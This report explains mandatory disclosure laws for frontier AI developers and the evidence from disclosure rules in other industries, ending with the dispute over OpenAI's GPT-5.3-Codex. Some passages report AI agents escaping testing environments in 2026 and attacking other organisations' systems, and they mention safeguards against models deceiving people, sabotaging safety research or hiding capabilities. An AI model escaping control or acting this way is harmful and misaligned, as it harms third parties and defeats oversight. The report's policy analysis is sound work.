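# Mandatory disclosure by AI developers as a tool of accountability and a source of risk

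## What AI developers can be made to disclose, and who wants it

Mandatory disclosure laws require AI companies to report facts about their models and conduct that they could otherwise keep private. The laws mostly target frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have passed such laws since 2024. Older, general rules on lobbying and campaign spending also apply to AI companies.

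The case for these laws starts from unequal knowledge. A developer follows a model through training, tests it for dangerous abilities, watches its own staff use it and reads the logs when something goes wrong. The people who would suffer from an accident or an attack see the product and whatever the company chooses to publish. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which California's governor requested, measures this gap with the 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index. The index scored 14 large developers on how much they told the public. The average score was 47% for information about risks, 31% for what the developers did to reduce those risks and 15% for the effects of their models once in use. The scores predate all three state laws. They also rest on reports the developers submitted themselves, so they measure how much the companies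 said but not whether it was true.

Disclosure is also limited to what a developer has found out. Bommasani and colleagues doubt that developers alone can fully understand a technology that spreads this fast. They want outside researchers to test models as well, but companies' terms of service often forbid this.

### What a company reports, to whom and when

Lawmakers usually define frontier developers by the computing power used to train their models, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps on decimal numbers. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) sets the threshold at 10²⁶ operations and counts later fine-tuning towards the total, according to the copy of the statute in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The bill's heavier duties apply only to developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than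 $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

These statutes mostly cover safety practices, which developers disclose in two documents, a safety framework and a system card. A safety framework is a developer's published account of which severe risks it tests for, at what thresholds it acts, and what it then does. These are usually catastrophic risks, which SB 53 defines as foreseeable and material risks that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in one incident of a listed kind, such as expert-level help with a biological weapon. A system card is the report a developer publishes with a particular model, describing its tests, results and safeguards. A reader needs both documents to judge whether the developer handled that model as it promised in its framework.

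Lawmakers also ask AI companies about their computing power, incidents, and political activity. Computing power gives some indication of what a company is about to build, and political activity is how it tries to shape the rules that bind it.

| What the company discloses | Usual form | Main recipient | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety practices | Safety framework, system card | The public, with redactions | At a yearly review, and at each release |
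| Computing power | Training totals, or the share given to a particular use | Regulators | On crossing a threshold, or on a schedule |
| Incidents | Short account of the event and why it qualifies | A government agency | Within hours or days of discovery |
| Political activity | Lobbying and campaign-finance filings | Government offices that publish them | On a schedule |

Who receives a disclosure matters as much as what it contains. Bommasani and colleagues argue that policy should often favour the public, because citizens, journalists and academics are often the first to notice harm and governments have few people to spare for the job. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) instead proposes that only governments see details of current and upcoming training runs. Reports on test results, incidents, near misses and safeguards would go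 to governments, independent experts and other developers, though a developer would receive them only if it contributed its own. The wider public would get nothing directly beyond what companies already publish. Developers could also disclose to auditors, who can read the raw records under a duty of confidence and publish only their judgement.

A disclosure duty that arises at release does not cover internal deployment, which is a company's use of its own model before or without public release. SB 53 defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, so a developer owes no public report on a model it keeps to itself. The statute leaves this large gap to a single channel, confidential summaries to a state agency. Release reports are also the wrong tool for catching incidents during testing. In 2026, AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic got out of testing environments and attacked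 other organisations' systems, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026).

### Two camps behind one bill

SB 53 drew support from groups that often disagree about which AI problems deserve attention first. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), a staff analysis of the bill, lists the state labour federation, the service workers' union SEIU and Tech Oversight California as supporters, along with Redwood Research, the AI Futures Project and the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative. Broadly, the first three worry about what large companies do with their power, and the other three worry about what advanced AI could do to everyone.

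Economic Security California Action, a co-sponsor of the bill, represents critics of corporate power. Its director, Teri Olle, said in a statement from the group that AI should benefit all, "not just a handful of corporations and their investors." In a release from Encode, another co-sponsor, she praised the bill's safety and transparency protections and complained that a "tiny handful of wealthy tech companies" have the computing power that research needs. Her sharpest words are about CalCompute, the public computing cluster that the bill set out to plan. The Economic Security Project also presented the cluster as a way to reduce the control that Amazon, Google and Microsoft have over computing. The same concern about concentrated power supports disclosure, because when a few companies make decisions with public consequences, outsiders need to know about those decisions to contest them.

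This camp takes its best examples from history. In 1954, as Bommasani and colleagues recount, tobacco manufacturers paid for public statements stressing uncertainty about smoking while privately funding research that confirmed the danger. ExxonMobil's researchers made projections of global warming that proved 63% to 83% accurate, while the company publicly called such projections speculative. Bommasani and colleagues say they do not attribute the same motives to AI companies. The parallel is also imperfect in a way that, if anything, strengthens the case for disclosure. Outsiders cannot run their own studies on a model that never leaves the company, whereas independent scientists had published the link between smoking and lung cancer by the 1950s. The tobacco companies' concealment therefore delayed the response to a danger that outsiders already knew about.

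People who worry about catastrophe see disclosure mainly as a warning system. Kolt and colleagues, several of whom worked at Google DeepMind, argue that without "meaningful visibility into the technology's design and use" policymakers cannot even decide what regulation should aim at. They expect reports to alert people to new risks, push careless developers to adopt the practices of careful ones, and let governments take steps that only they can take. For instance, if a developer reported that a model had gained a new biological capability, national security experts could propose further tests. Kolt and colleagues also want developers to report near misses, which databases of AI harms have tended to leave out.

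Near misses matter more in AI than in most fields. Car regulators can learn from thousands of crashes, but a government that waits for several AI catastrophes before drawing conclusions has already failed. Policymakers therefore face what the literature calls an evidence dilemma, in which rules made early may prove useless or harmful, but waiting for evidence may mean acting after the damage is done. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report (Ziosi et al., 2026), describes SB 53 as an attempt to ease the dilemma by producing evidence for later policy.

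So both camps can vote for the same bill while wanting different things from it. A confidential report to a competent agency may satisfy someone who wants early warning, but it does much less for someone who thinks the agency may fall under the industry's influence and wants journalists, unions and competitors to be able to read the report.

### Reasons to object

The California Chamber of Commerce, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet made the industry's fullest case against SB 53 in a joint letter, which the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection reproduced. They asked for amendments but did not oppose the bill outright.

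Security was one of the groups' main concerns. A state office that collects summaries of what could go wrong inside AI companies becomes a target for criminals and foreign governments, and the groups warned that without "ironclad safeguards" disclosure could make Californians less safe. They cited the California Report, but the passage they quoted does not support their point well. It urges care with specific details of concrete vulnerabilities and accepts that developers can publish general details of risks, whereas the bill asked for summaries filed in confidence. Their concern about whether the state can keep those summaries secure does not depend on the citation, however. Publication can also create an information hazard, which is a risk that arises from the spread of true information. For example, a published test report could show an attacker which safeguard is weak.

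On competition, the letter objected to how the bill protected trade secrets, or information that is valuable because rivals do not know it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. SB 53 lets a company redact trade secrets if it describes and justifies the redactions. The trade groups preferred no duty to disclose this material at all, which would leave readers unaware that anything was missing. Their complaint about the revenue threshold was stronger. A small company can build a powerful model, as the Chinese developer DeepSeek did, and Bommasani and colleagues had also cautioned against thresholds based on company size.

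The complaints about cost concerned deadlines and fines. The groups said that companies may not know all the facts within the 15 days allowed for an incident report, that a penalty of up to $1 million was excessive for "a possible paperwork error", and that companies should have 60 days to correct mistakes. The developers exposed to that penalty would pay at most 0.2% of a year's revenue for each violation, which is hard to call crushing. Complying with overlapping duties in several jurisdictions is a more serious expense, and Bommasani and colleagues asked lawmakers to harmonise those duties.

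Supporters of disclosure also worry, as much as opponents do, that companies will file documents that inform nobody. SB 53 sets no particular standard for what a framework must contain. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted that the reports developers publish with their models already vary so widely in depth that some models may look safer than others merely because of how their developers write. This concern is a reason to ask for stricter formats and outside checks, which is the opposite of what the trade groups wanted.

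### From pledges to statutes

The first commitments were voluntary. In 2023, leading developers promised the White House to report their systems' "capabilities, limitations, and areas of appropriate and inappropriate use" (quoted in Kolt and colleagues). In 2024, companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul, which combined public transparency with more detail for trusted recipients such as their home governments. President Biden's executive order on AI required developers to report to the federal government on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but President Trump rescinded it.

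California's legislature then passed Senate Bill 1047, which went much further than disclosure. It would have barred the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk, required outside audits, and made developers keep the ability to shut their models down. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, writing that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security", and he asked a group of academics for advice.

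In June 2025, Bommasani and colleagues published the California Report, whose motto is "trust but verify". They accept that developers know their technology best and that policy should draw on that knowledge. But they hold that a company's word is not enough, since the tobacco and oil companies also knew a great deal and misled the public anyway. They therefore want developers to disclose claims that others can check through outside evaluations, protected whistleblowing and incident reports. In *California Governor's Report Sidesteps AI Liability*, Stein and Harris (2025) thought this was too lenient on the companies. Although Harris had reviewed the draft, he and Stein complained that the final text gave no substantive attention to liability (the right of injured people to sue) and that its timing would stall any bill on the subject until at least 2026. Their criticism identifies a real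 limit of disclosure laws, which may produce evidence that helps a victim in court but do not by themselves give the victim a legal claim.

Three weeks after the report, Anthropic's *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (2025) proposed legally requiring the largest developers to publish a safety framework, certify that they follow it, and issue a system card with each model they deploy. Anthropic suggested that a developer might count as large if, for example, it had annual revenue of around $100 million or spent around $1 billion a year on research or capital. The proposal would make it illegal for a company to lie about following its framework, partly so that existing whistleblower statutes, which often protect only employees who report illegal acts, would apply.

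Anthropic's main reason for the proposal was that companies could withdraw voluntary disclosures as models became more powerful, and a legal duty would prevent this. In its later letter supporting SB 53, it added that competition could tempt developers to cut back their safety and disclosure programmes. This plausibly explains why a company might want a rule that binds both itself and its rivals. The mandate would also require little new work from Anthropic, which already published both of the required documents. Anthropic warned in the proposal against rigid government standards, and its list of core tenets included neither incident reports nor outside audits.

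SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025, went beyond Anthropic's list by requiring incident reports. According to its preamble, the legislature replaced pledges with law because not every developer was providing reports that were "consistent and sufficient". Under pressure from opponents, lawmakers dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030 and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million before the bill passed. New York's RAISE Act followed in December 2025 and Illinois's Senate Bill 315 in July 2026. Illinois became the first state to require annual independent audits of frontier developers, according to National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance*. The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, has its own documentation requirements for general-purpose models.

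The escapes of AI agents in 2026 reopened the debate over AI rules in California. In September Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend stronger rules, and on November 18 he presented the resulting plan in Washington. It would extend incident reporting to losses of control such as the July attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI company Hugging Face, and it seeks to ensure that auditors produce accurate assessments rather than what the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom arrives in D.C. with an AI plan* (2026) calls "regulatory theater". The plan would also cut the deadline for reporting critical incidents from 15 days to 48 hours and require developers to disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. The recommendations are not yet binding, but legislators can introduce bills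 when they return to Sacramento on December 7.

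## How disclosure is meant to change conduct, and what it did in other industries

Legislators who pass disclosure laws expect companies to behave better once outsiders can see what they do. Researchers have tested that expectation in factories, restaurants, hospitals and mines, with mixed results. The theory behind their work starts from the question of why a company with a good safety record would need a law to make it publish that record.

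### Why companies keep quiet without a law

The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each argued in 1981 that firms would disclose the quality of their products without a mandate. Suppose that every firm knows its product's quality and can prove it at no cost, and that buyers know this. Quality is spread evenly from 0 to 100, and buyers pay whatever quality they expect. If all firms stayed silent, buyers would expect 50 from each. A firm at 90 would lose 40 by staying silent, so it would disclose, and so would every other firm above 50. Buyers would then know that the silent firms lie between 0 and 50 and would pay them 25, which gives every firm above 25 a reason to disclose. The process continues until only the worst firm has nothing to gain from disclosing. Economists call this unravelling, and it makes a mandate look pointless because buyers can treat silence as a sign of low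 quality.

Dranove and Jin (2010), in *Quality Disclosure and Certification*, a review of the research, list eight assumptions that this result needs. One is that disclosure costs nothing. Let it cost 20 instead, for tests, staff and lawyers, and let t be the quality of a firm that does equally well either way. If the firm discloses, it keeps t − 20. If it stays silent, buyers see only a firm somewhere between 0 and t and pay the average, t/2. The cut-off therefore solves

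t − 20 = t/2, which gives t = 40.

Every firm below 40 stays silent, and buyers pay each of them 20. A firm at 30 could prove it deserves more, but after paying for the proof it would have only 10 left.

The case for a mandate is weak if firms stay silent only because disclosure is costly. Buyers in the example value the silent firms correctly on average, and a mandate would make each of those firms spend 20 to correct its individual price. Dranove and Jin report that Boyan Jovanovic showed in 1982 that mandates require too much disclosure when cost is the only reason for silence. The case is stronger if firms can improve their quality. A silent firm that raises its quality from 10 to 30 still receives 20, so it has no reason to pay for the improvement. Under a mandate, the same improvement would raise its price by 20. The better argument for compulsory disclosure is therefore that it rewards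 good conduct, which requires evidence that firms change their conduct in response.

Unravelling also requires buyers to treat silence as a sign of low quality. Suppose disclosure is free again, but half the buyers assume that a silent firm is average and value it at 50. If the price settles midway between the two groups' valuations, the cut-off solves t = 25 + t/4, and the worst third of firms stay silent. Restoring the disclosure cost of 20 raises the cut-off to 60. Few restaurants showed diners their hygiene reports until regulators required it, much as this version predicts.

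The assumption that buyers will pay for every improvement in quality matters more for AI, because the victims of an AI-assisted attack may never have bought anything from the developer. If buyers in the example with the cost of 20 paid only 40% as much for each point of safety, even a perfectly safe firm would earn 40 − 20 = 20 by disclosing, the same as it would earn if every firm stayed silent. No firm would therefore gain by disclosing.

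Other obstacles arise in a small industry with unsettled science. Ronald Dye showed in 1985 that firms with bad results can hide among firms that have no results, because outsiders cannot tell them apart. An AI developer that found a danger may publish as little as one that never looked for it. Dranove and Jin describe models in which two competitors both withhold information, even when disclosure is free, because a clear comparison would push them into a price war. A firm with good results this year may also fear having to publish worse ones later. AI developers score low on average in the transparency index that Bommasani and colleagues cite, which suggests that unravelling has not happened in this industry.

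Mandatory disclosure may lead a company to investigate less, because it must publish whatever it finds. Dranove and Jin give the example of a drug company that limits its studies of side effects because it would have to disclose the findings. A law that required AI developers to publish test results, but didn't specify which tests they must run, would create the same incentive.

### From a published fact to a changed practice

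In *Full Disclosure*, Fung, Graham and Weil (2007) compared eighteen disclosure policies and described the steps by which such a policy can work, which they call the action cycle. An organisation publishes facts that the law requires, users take in the information, and some of them act differently. The organisation then notices the change and alters its practices. Fung and colleagues say a policy has effects once users change their behaviour, but they call it effective only if the organisation's response significantly advances the policy's aim. For example, diners may avoid a restaurant with a bad hygiene grade without anyone becoming less likely to fall ill.

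Many disclosure policies fail because users never act on the information. Fung and colleagues found that people use new information when it helps them get something they already want, fits the way they usually make decisions, and is easy to understand. A fuel-economy sticker on a new car meets all three conditions. The data sheets on hazardous chemicals that American employers have had to provide since 1983 do badly by these standards. One study found that workers understood only about 60% of what the sheets contained, and even a worker who understands a sheet fully may be unable to change jobs or persuade the manager to use another chemical. The colour-coded terrorism alerts that the US government introduced in 2002 were easy to understand, but people did not know what to do when the colour changed.

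The cycle can also break on the company's side. Managers may not notice that customers have left, or may think they left because of the price. They may also find it cheaper to improve the published figure than to improve what it measures.

*Customers and investors* fit the action cycle better than other users do. Customers can buy elsewhere and investors can sell their shares, if they have an alternative and a stake in the outcome. An investor who doesn't care about strangers' safety may still care about an accident that would lead to lawsuits.

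*Liability for false statements* can work even if nobody reads a disclosure when it is published, because prosecutors, shareholders and injured people can later compare what a company said about its safety practices with what it did. But the threat of liability gives careful lawyers a reason to write vaguely, and it does not stop everyone from making false statements. Enron, an American energy trader, had to publish its profits and losses under one of the country's oldest disclosure systems. Its executives hid huge losses anyway, according to prosecutors, and the company's collapse in 2001 destroyed many investors' life savings.

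*Regulators* can learn from reports and then use other powers. In 2000 Congress required carmakers to disclose how easily their vehicles roll over, and Dranove and Jin credit that requirement with helping to bring about minimum standards five years later. How well this works depends on the agency. Kolt and colleagues want the recipients of AI reports to be able to keep secrets, understand the technology, act on what they learn and stay impartial, a combination they call a "muscle" that governments have yet to develop. Authorities may also fail to act on what is already known. Bommasani and colleagues give the example of the first computer worm, released by Robert Tappan Morris in 1988, which infected 5–10% of all machines on the internet within a day. Researchers had pointed out the underlying weaknesses long before, but the authorities convicted Morris and left most of those weaknesses in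 place.

*Comparison with peers* appeals to professional pride and spreads know-how. Engineers who read a rival's report may copy a better method, and Kolt and colleagues expect AI developers to revise their own safety thresholds when others report new dangers. Comparison only works if the reports are comparable. It can backfire, since a company that learns it is well ahead of its rivals may decide it has been spending too much.

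Disclosure draws *attention inside the firm* because the firm has to gather the figures and put an executive's name to them. In 1988, Monsanto's chief executive promised to cut the company's toxic air emissions by 90%, before the US government had published the first national figures on toxic emissions and before any customer had reacted. This effect fades if executives hand the report to a compliance office and stop reading it.

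### Factories, restaurants, hospitals, mines and supply chains

Congress created the Toxics Release Inventory in 1986. Factories must report each year how much of each listed chemical they release, and the Environmental Protection Agency publishes the figures for each plant. Reported releases fell by nearly half in roughly the first decade. James Hamilton (1995) estimated that the companies in the inventory lost an average of $4.1 million in market value on the day in 1989 when the agency first published the figures. Shameek Konar and Mark Cohen (1997) found that the companies whose shares fell most later cut their emissions more than their industry peers did.

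The fall of nearly half is much harder to interpret. Factories across the country started reporting at the same time, so researchers have no obvious comparison group, and Congress tightened the Clean Air Act in 1990. Companies also estimate many of the figures themselves. A plant has to report only if it uses more than a set amount of a chemical, so one that falls just below the threshold drops out of the data even though it still pollutes. Lori Bennear (2008) estimated that plants dropping out this way could explain up to 40% of the reported decline in Massachusetts. AI laws that apply only above a threshold of computing power could likewise show an apparent improvement when developers have merely moved below the threshold.

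Los Angeles County's restaurant grades long looked like the clearest success of disclosure. From January 1998 the county gave restaurants an A, B or C to display at the entrance. Ginger Zhe Jin and Phillip Leslie reported in 2003 that hygiene scores rose by about 5%, that an A brought a restaurant about 5% more revenue, and that hospital admissions for food-borne illness fell by 20%. To estimate the fall in admissions, they compared Los Angeles with the rest of California before and after the change, and used admissions for other digestive disorders as a second comparison. Nearly 30 jurisdictions around the world then adopted grading. Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (2019), found that officials or commentators cited the illness result in 61% of the debates they could identify.

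Ho and colleagues had meant to build on that finding with a randomised trial of restaurant grades in Seattle. While designing it, they noticed that hospital admissions fluctuated too much for them to detect even a 20% effect, so they went back to the California data to see why one had shown up there. They collected 26 years of admissions, compared with Jin and Leslie's five, along with decades of laboratory-confirmed illnesses. They found that one of the largest salmonella outbreaks in the state's history, caused mainly by contaminated eggs, had struck Southern California just before grading began. As the outbreak ended, illness fell across the region whether or not a county graded its restaurants. In 1998 the salmonella rate dropped by 20% in Los Angeles and by 41% in neighbouring Orange County, which had no grades.

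The team then ran the original statistical model on the rest of Southern California as if grading had begun there too, and found an effect of about the same size. The model also wrongly assumed that food-borne and other digestive illnesses followed the same trend outside Los Angeles, when the two moved in opposite directions. After correcting this flaw and using the rest of Southern California as the comparison, the team estimated the effect of mandatory grading to be zero.

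Jin and Leslie (2019) replied in the same journal under the same title. They stood by a decline relative to central and northern California, conceded that it was insignificant relative to the rest of southern California, and suggested that the Los Angeles rules might have improved hygiene in neighbouring counties as well. Ho and colleagues had tested for such spillovers and found no significant sign of them, and spillovers seem unlikely in San Diego, which is 120 miles away. The outbreak is the more convincing explanation, but the re-analysis does not prove that grades have no effect. Given its standard error, the corrected estimate is compatible with anything from an 18% fall in admissions to a 22% rise. In a working-paper version, Ho and colleagues acknowledged that the better designs lack the statistical power to detect even substantial effects.

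The evidence for the early part of the action cycle still stands, because Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the findings on hygiene scores and revenue. Customers may well have responded to the grades. But even the higher scores are open to doubt, because the Transparency Policy Project, the research group behind *Full Disclosure*, reports some evidence that inspectors became more lenient over time. An inspector who knows that deducting one more point would lose a restaurant its A may choose not to deduct it.

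David Dranove, Daniel Kessler and colleagues (2003) concluded that disclosure in cardiac surgery had left patients worse off, at least in the short run. New York and Pennsylvania began publishing death rates for heart bypass operations in the early 1990s, adjusted for how ill the patients had been. The researchers compared elderly patients in those two states with patients elsewhere, before and after publication, and found that surgeons and hospitals had shifted their operations towards healthier patients. A doctor can see signs of frailty that the adjustment formula leaves out, so turning frail patients away improves the published figure without improving the surgery. The published rates did help to match patients with suitable hospitals, but on balance spending rose and health outcomes got worse, above all for the sickest.

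Mine safety offers the most encouraging result. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required mine owners that file with the US Securities and Exchange Commission to include their safety records in their financial reports. The government already published those records on a website, so the law changed only where the information appeared. Hans Christensen, Eric Floyd and colleagues (2017) compared these owners' mines with mines whose owners do not file with the commission. Safety citations fell by 11% and injuries by 13% relative to the comparison group, while labour productivity fell by about 0.9%. Share prices and mutual-fund holdings also changed, which suggests that investors had previously overlooked the records. The comparison may overstate the effect of disclosure, because an explosion at the Upper Big Branch mine killed 29 people in April 2010, and listed companies may have faced more pressure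 afterwards than private ones.

The UK's Modern Slavery Act of 2015 requires companies with a turnover of at least £36 million to publish a yearly statement on what they have done to keep forced labour out of their business and supply chains. A company complies even if it states that it has done nothing. The government can ask a court to order a missing statement, but the Act sets no fine for failing to publish one. An independent review for the government in 2019, led by Frank Field, Maria Miller and Elizabeth Butler-Sloss, estimated that about 40% of the companies covered were not complying at all. Nobody has a reliable count of forced labour in these supply chains, so the evidence is limited to whether companies met the reporting requirement.

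### The case for giving up on mandates

Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider, two American law professors, think mandatory disclosure usually fails. In *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* (2011) they called it a "spectacular failure", and in their book *More Than You Wanted to Know* (2014) they urged lawmakers to stop relying on it. They argue that disclosure helps only if lawmakers choose the right facts, companies explain them clearly, and people read, understand and use them. Most people do not want to study every decision they face, and each new form competes with the others for their attention. Shorter forms do not solve the problem, because the decision remains complicated.

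Some of the evidence supports critics of mandatory disclosure. According to Ho and colleagues, earlier researchers found that ratings led patients to better nursing homes, but only minimally, and that school grades moved house prices at first, then less as the grades fluctuated from year to year. Ben-Shahar and Schneider had once accepted the Los Angeles restaurant grades as a model of simplification, but by 2014, five years before the re-analysis appeared, they were doubtful about the drop in illness.

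Fung and colleagues agree that many of these policies fail, and they attribute the failures to poor design. Their model of good design was Los Angeles, which now looks like weak evidence. *Digitizing Disclosure*, a study with the review site Yelp and the city of San Francisco, gives *Full Disclosure* better support. Posting hygiene scores on Yelp reduced customers' intentions to buy from low-scoring restaurants by 12% relative to others. A prominent warning on the worst restaurants reduced those intentions by a further 9% and made the restaurants less likely to receive a second warning. The city already had the scores, so much of the gain came from showing them where people were choosing a meal.

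Another reply is that disclosure can work even if the public reads nothing. George Loewenstein, Cass Sunstein and Russell Golman (2014), who also found little data supporting disclosure policies, concluded that disclosure often has little effect on its audience but changes the behaviour of those who must disclose, sometimes for the worse. The mines and the heart surgeons fit that description well. Intermediaries can also read disclosures for other people, as travel agents do with airline records, although Fung and colleagues warn that agents may have their own aims.

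Ben-Shahar and Schneider write mainly about ordinary people making unfamiliar and complicated choices, so much of their argument does not apply to AI safety reports, whose likely readers are regulators, researchers and rival developers. They also argue, more persuasively here, that legislatures choose disclosure because it costs the public budget almost nothing and meets little opposition, and that it can then replace rules that would protect people directly. SB 53, which succeeded the vetoed SB 1047, fits that description. Supporters can answer that the reports will show which stronger rules are worth having, as the rollover ratings did, but that holds only if someone uses the reports to write those rules.

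### Which conditions AI meets

The mine owners had to publish figures they did not produce. Federal inspectors wrote the citations, and an injury means roughly the same thing at one mine as at another. AI developers mostly test their own models with tests they have chosen, and readers cannot rank companies by safety because there is no accepted measure of it. Illinois's yearly audits will add some independence, but they cannot provide a common measure until researchers agree on one. Until then, AI disclosure also shares the weakness of the surgical report cards, because developers can choose tests their models do well on or prepare their models for the tests.

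Disclosed safety records are also less informative when accidents are rare. Mines have injuries every year, so owners and investors can tell whether safety is improving. An AI developer could run serious risks for years without a catastrophe, and its published record would still be spotless. Aviation regulators deal with rare disasters by collecting reports of near misses, and AI regulators will probably have to do the same.

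AI companies' disclosures are more likely to be read and enforced than modern slavery statements. Only a small number of companies train frontier models, so an agency or a newspaper could read every framework they publish, which nobody could do with thousands of modern slavery statements. California's law, SB 53, also carries a fine, unlike Britain's Modern Slavery Act. Fung and colleagues also found that disclosure systems tend to decay unless organised groups use the information, some of the companies benefit, and the content is easy to follow. SB 53 has organised supporters, and at least one company, Anthropic, stands to gain from it, but the content disclosed is not easy to follow.

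Pressure from customers is the weakest way for disclosure to change a developer's conduct. Businesses that buy AI services can switch between several developers, and they will do so over outages or data leaks that hurt them directly, but they have much less reason to switch over a risk that falls mostly on other people. For catastrophic risks, disclosure is therefore more likely to change conduct through regulators, liability and the attention of a developer's own executives. Its effect depends heavily on whether the agencies that receive the reports have staff who can understand them and the power to act on them.

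## Published safety frameworks under California, New York and Illinois law

California's SB 53, in force since January 1, 2026, requires an AI developer to publish a safety framework and follow it. The developer chooses which safety measures the framework contains, but the state's Attorney General can sue if the developer doesn't follow them. New York and Illinois have adopted much of the same text.

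### What SB 53 requires

A company becomes a frontier developer once it starts training a model that it intends to train with more than 10²⁶ operations, so its duties can begin before the model is finished. Only developers with more than $500 million in revenue, which the statute calls large frontier developers, must publish a framework. The others must publish a short report with each model and be truthful about catastrophic risk.

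According to the copy of the statute in AGORA, the framework must describe how the developer approaches ten subjects. Four concern preparing a model for release: how the developer sets and tests thresholds for dangerous capabilities, what safeguards it applies once a model crosses one, how it reviews the test results and safeguards before releasing the model or using it extensively in-house, and how it uses outside assessors. Three concern problems inside the company, namely theft of unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), critical safety incidents, and internal use of a model that bypasses oversight. The other three are the standards the developer draws on, how it updates the framework, and the internal governance that makes staff carry it out.

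Requiring a developer to explain how it "approaches" a subject is undemanding. For example, a developer must explain how it approaches outside assessment, but no clause sets a minimum number of outside tests. The developer must review its framework every year, and if it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. No agency has to approve the original or the revised framework.

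Every frontier developer must also publish a transparency report with each new or substantially modified model. The basic version lists the company's website, a way to contact it, the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses and any general restrictions on use. A developer could provide all of this on one page without mentioning any danger. Large developers must add summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and other steps taken under the framework. They can put all this in a system card. They also have some say over when they must publish a report, because they must explain in their frameworks how they decide that a model has changed enough to need one.

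Frontier developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. Large developers also may not make such statements about whether they follow their frameworks. The ban applies to any such statement, which would include one in an interview or blog post, but it exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances.

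Only the Attorney General can bring a case, and can seek up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. A large developer is liable if it fails to publish or file a required document, makes a banned statement, fails to report an incident or breaks its own framework. Smaller frontier developers face no fine under this statute, even for lying about catastrophic risk. The statute doesn't explain how to count violations, so a developer that releases a model without a promised safeguard and leaves it on the market for 100 days might have committed one violation or 100.

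### How a promise becomes a duty

A developer might write in its framework that it will monitor any model capable of serious cyberattacks for signs of deception. Before SB 53, it would mostly have lost some trust by breaking that promise. Now the Attorney General can seek a penalty by proving that the model was capable of such attacks and that the developer didn't monitor it. The Attorney General doesn't have to prove that anyone was harmed or that monitoring would have been worth the money. American regulators have long policed privacy policies in a similar way, by suing companies that break voluntary promises.

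This approach spares legislators from writing technical standards for a technology that changes every few months. It also draws on what developers know about their own models, as Bommasani and colleagues had recommended in the California Report.

But the developer also decides how much the law can hold it to. Imagine that a second company promises only "appropriate safeguards where warranted", and that both companies release equally capable models without monitoring them. The first has broken the law and the second probably hasn't, although the models are equally dangerous and the first company's framework told the public more. A lawyer advising either company on its next framework therefore has a reason to prefer the second company's wording.

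A developer can also weaken a commitment it no longer wants to keep. SB 53 sets no waiting period before a revised framework takes effect, so a company could drop a safeguard shortly before releasing the model that would have needed it. The company would have to publish its reasons, which critics could then challenge. That criticism would hurt a company that cares about its reputation, but much less than delaying a product would.

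### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public test came within six weeks. On February 5, 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, and classified it as "high" in cybersecurity risk under its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework. No earlier OpenAI model had reached that level. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* that the framework requires special safeguards for models at that level, meant to stop them from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what they can do. The Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53, saying the company did not appear to have put these safeguards in place before release.

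OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework. In the safety report it published with the model, it said that high cyber risk triggers the extra safeguards only "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work for long stretches without human help. It believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked that ability. OpenAI conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said the passage in the safety report was meant to clarify it.

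OpenAI's defence works only if the framework makes autonomy a condition for the safeguards and the model lacks autonomy. If the safeguards were missing, OpenAI's critics need to refute only one of those claims.

Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode, which co-sponsored SB 53, read the documents and wrote of the wording that "it doesn't look ambiguous to me." The Midas Project argued that even if the rules were unclear, OpenAI should have clarified them before the release. The complaint is fair, since OpenAI wrote the framework and could have changed it at any time. Courts often read an ambiguous contract against the party that drafted it, but SB 53 contains no such rule for frameworks.

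The evidence on autonomy is also weak. OpenAI relied on the judgement of internal experts, including its Safety Advisory Group, and on proxy evaluations, which test abilities it thinks correlate with long-range autonomy. It acknowledged that it has no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy itself. The Midas Project pointed out that OpenAI's previous, less advanced model had already topped global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) promotes the model for "long-running tasks that involve research, tool use, and complex execution", but it also describes a user steering the work, so the phrase doesn't establish whether the model has long-range autonomy. If OpenAI's reading is right, the safeguards depend on a property that only OpenAI assesses, with tests it considers provisional.

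SB 53 raises two further problems for OpenAI. Its good-faith exemption covers statements but not the duty to comply with the framework, so an honest misreading could still be a violation, although a court might treat it as less severe. And if the "in conjunction with" passage narrowed the framework, that may have been a material change, which would require OpenAI to publish the revised framework and justify the change. A company can avoid that requirement if it can call such a change a clarification.

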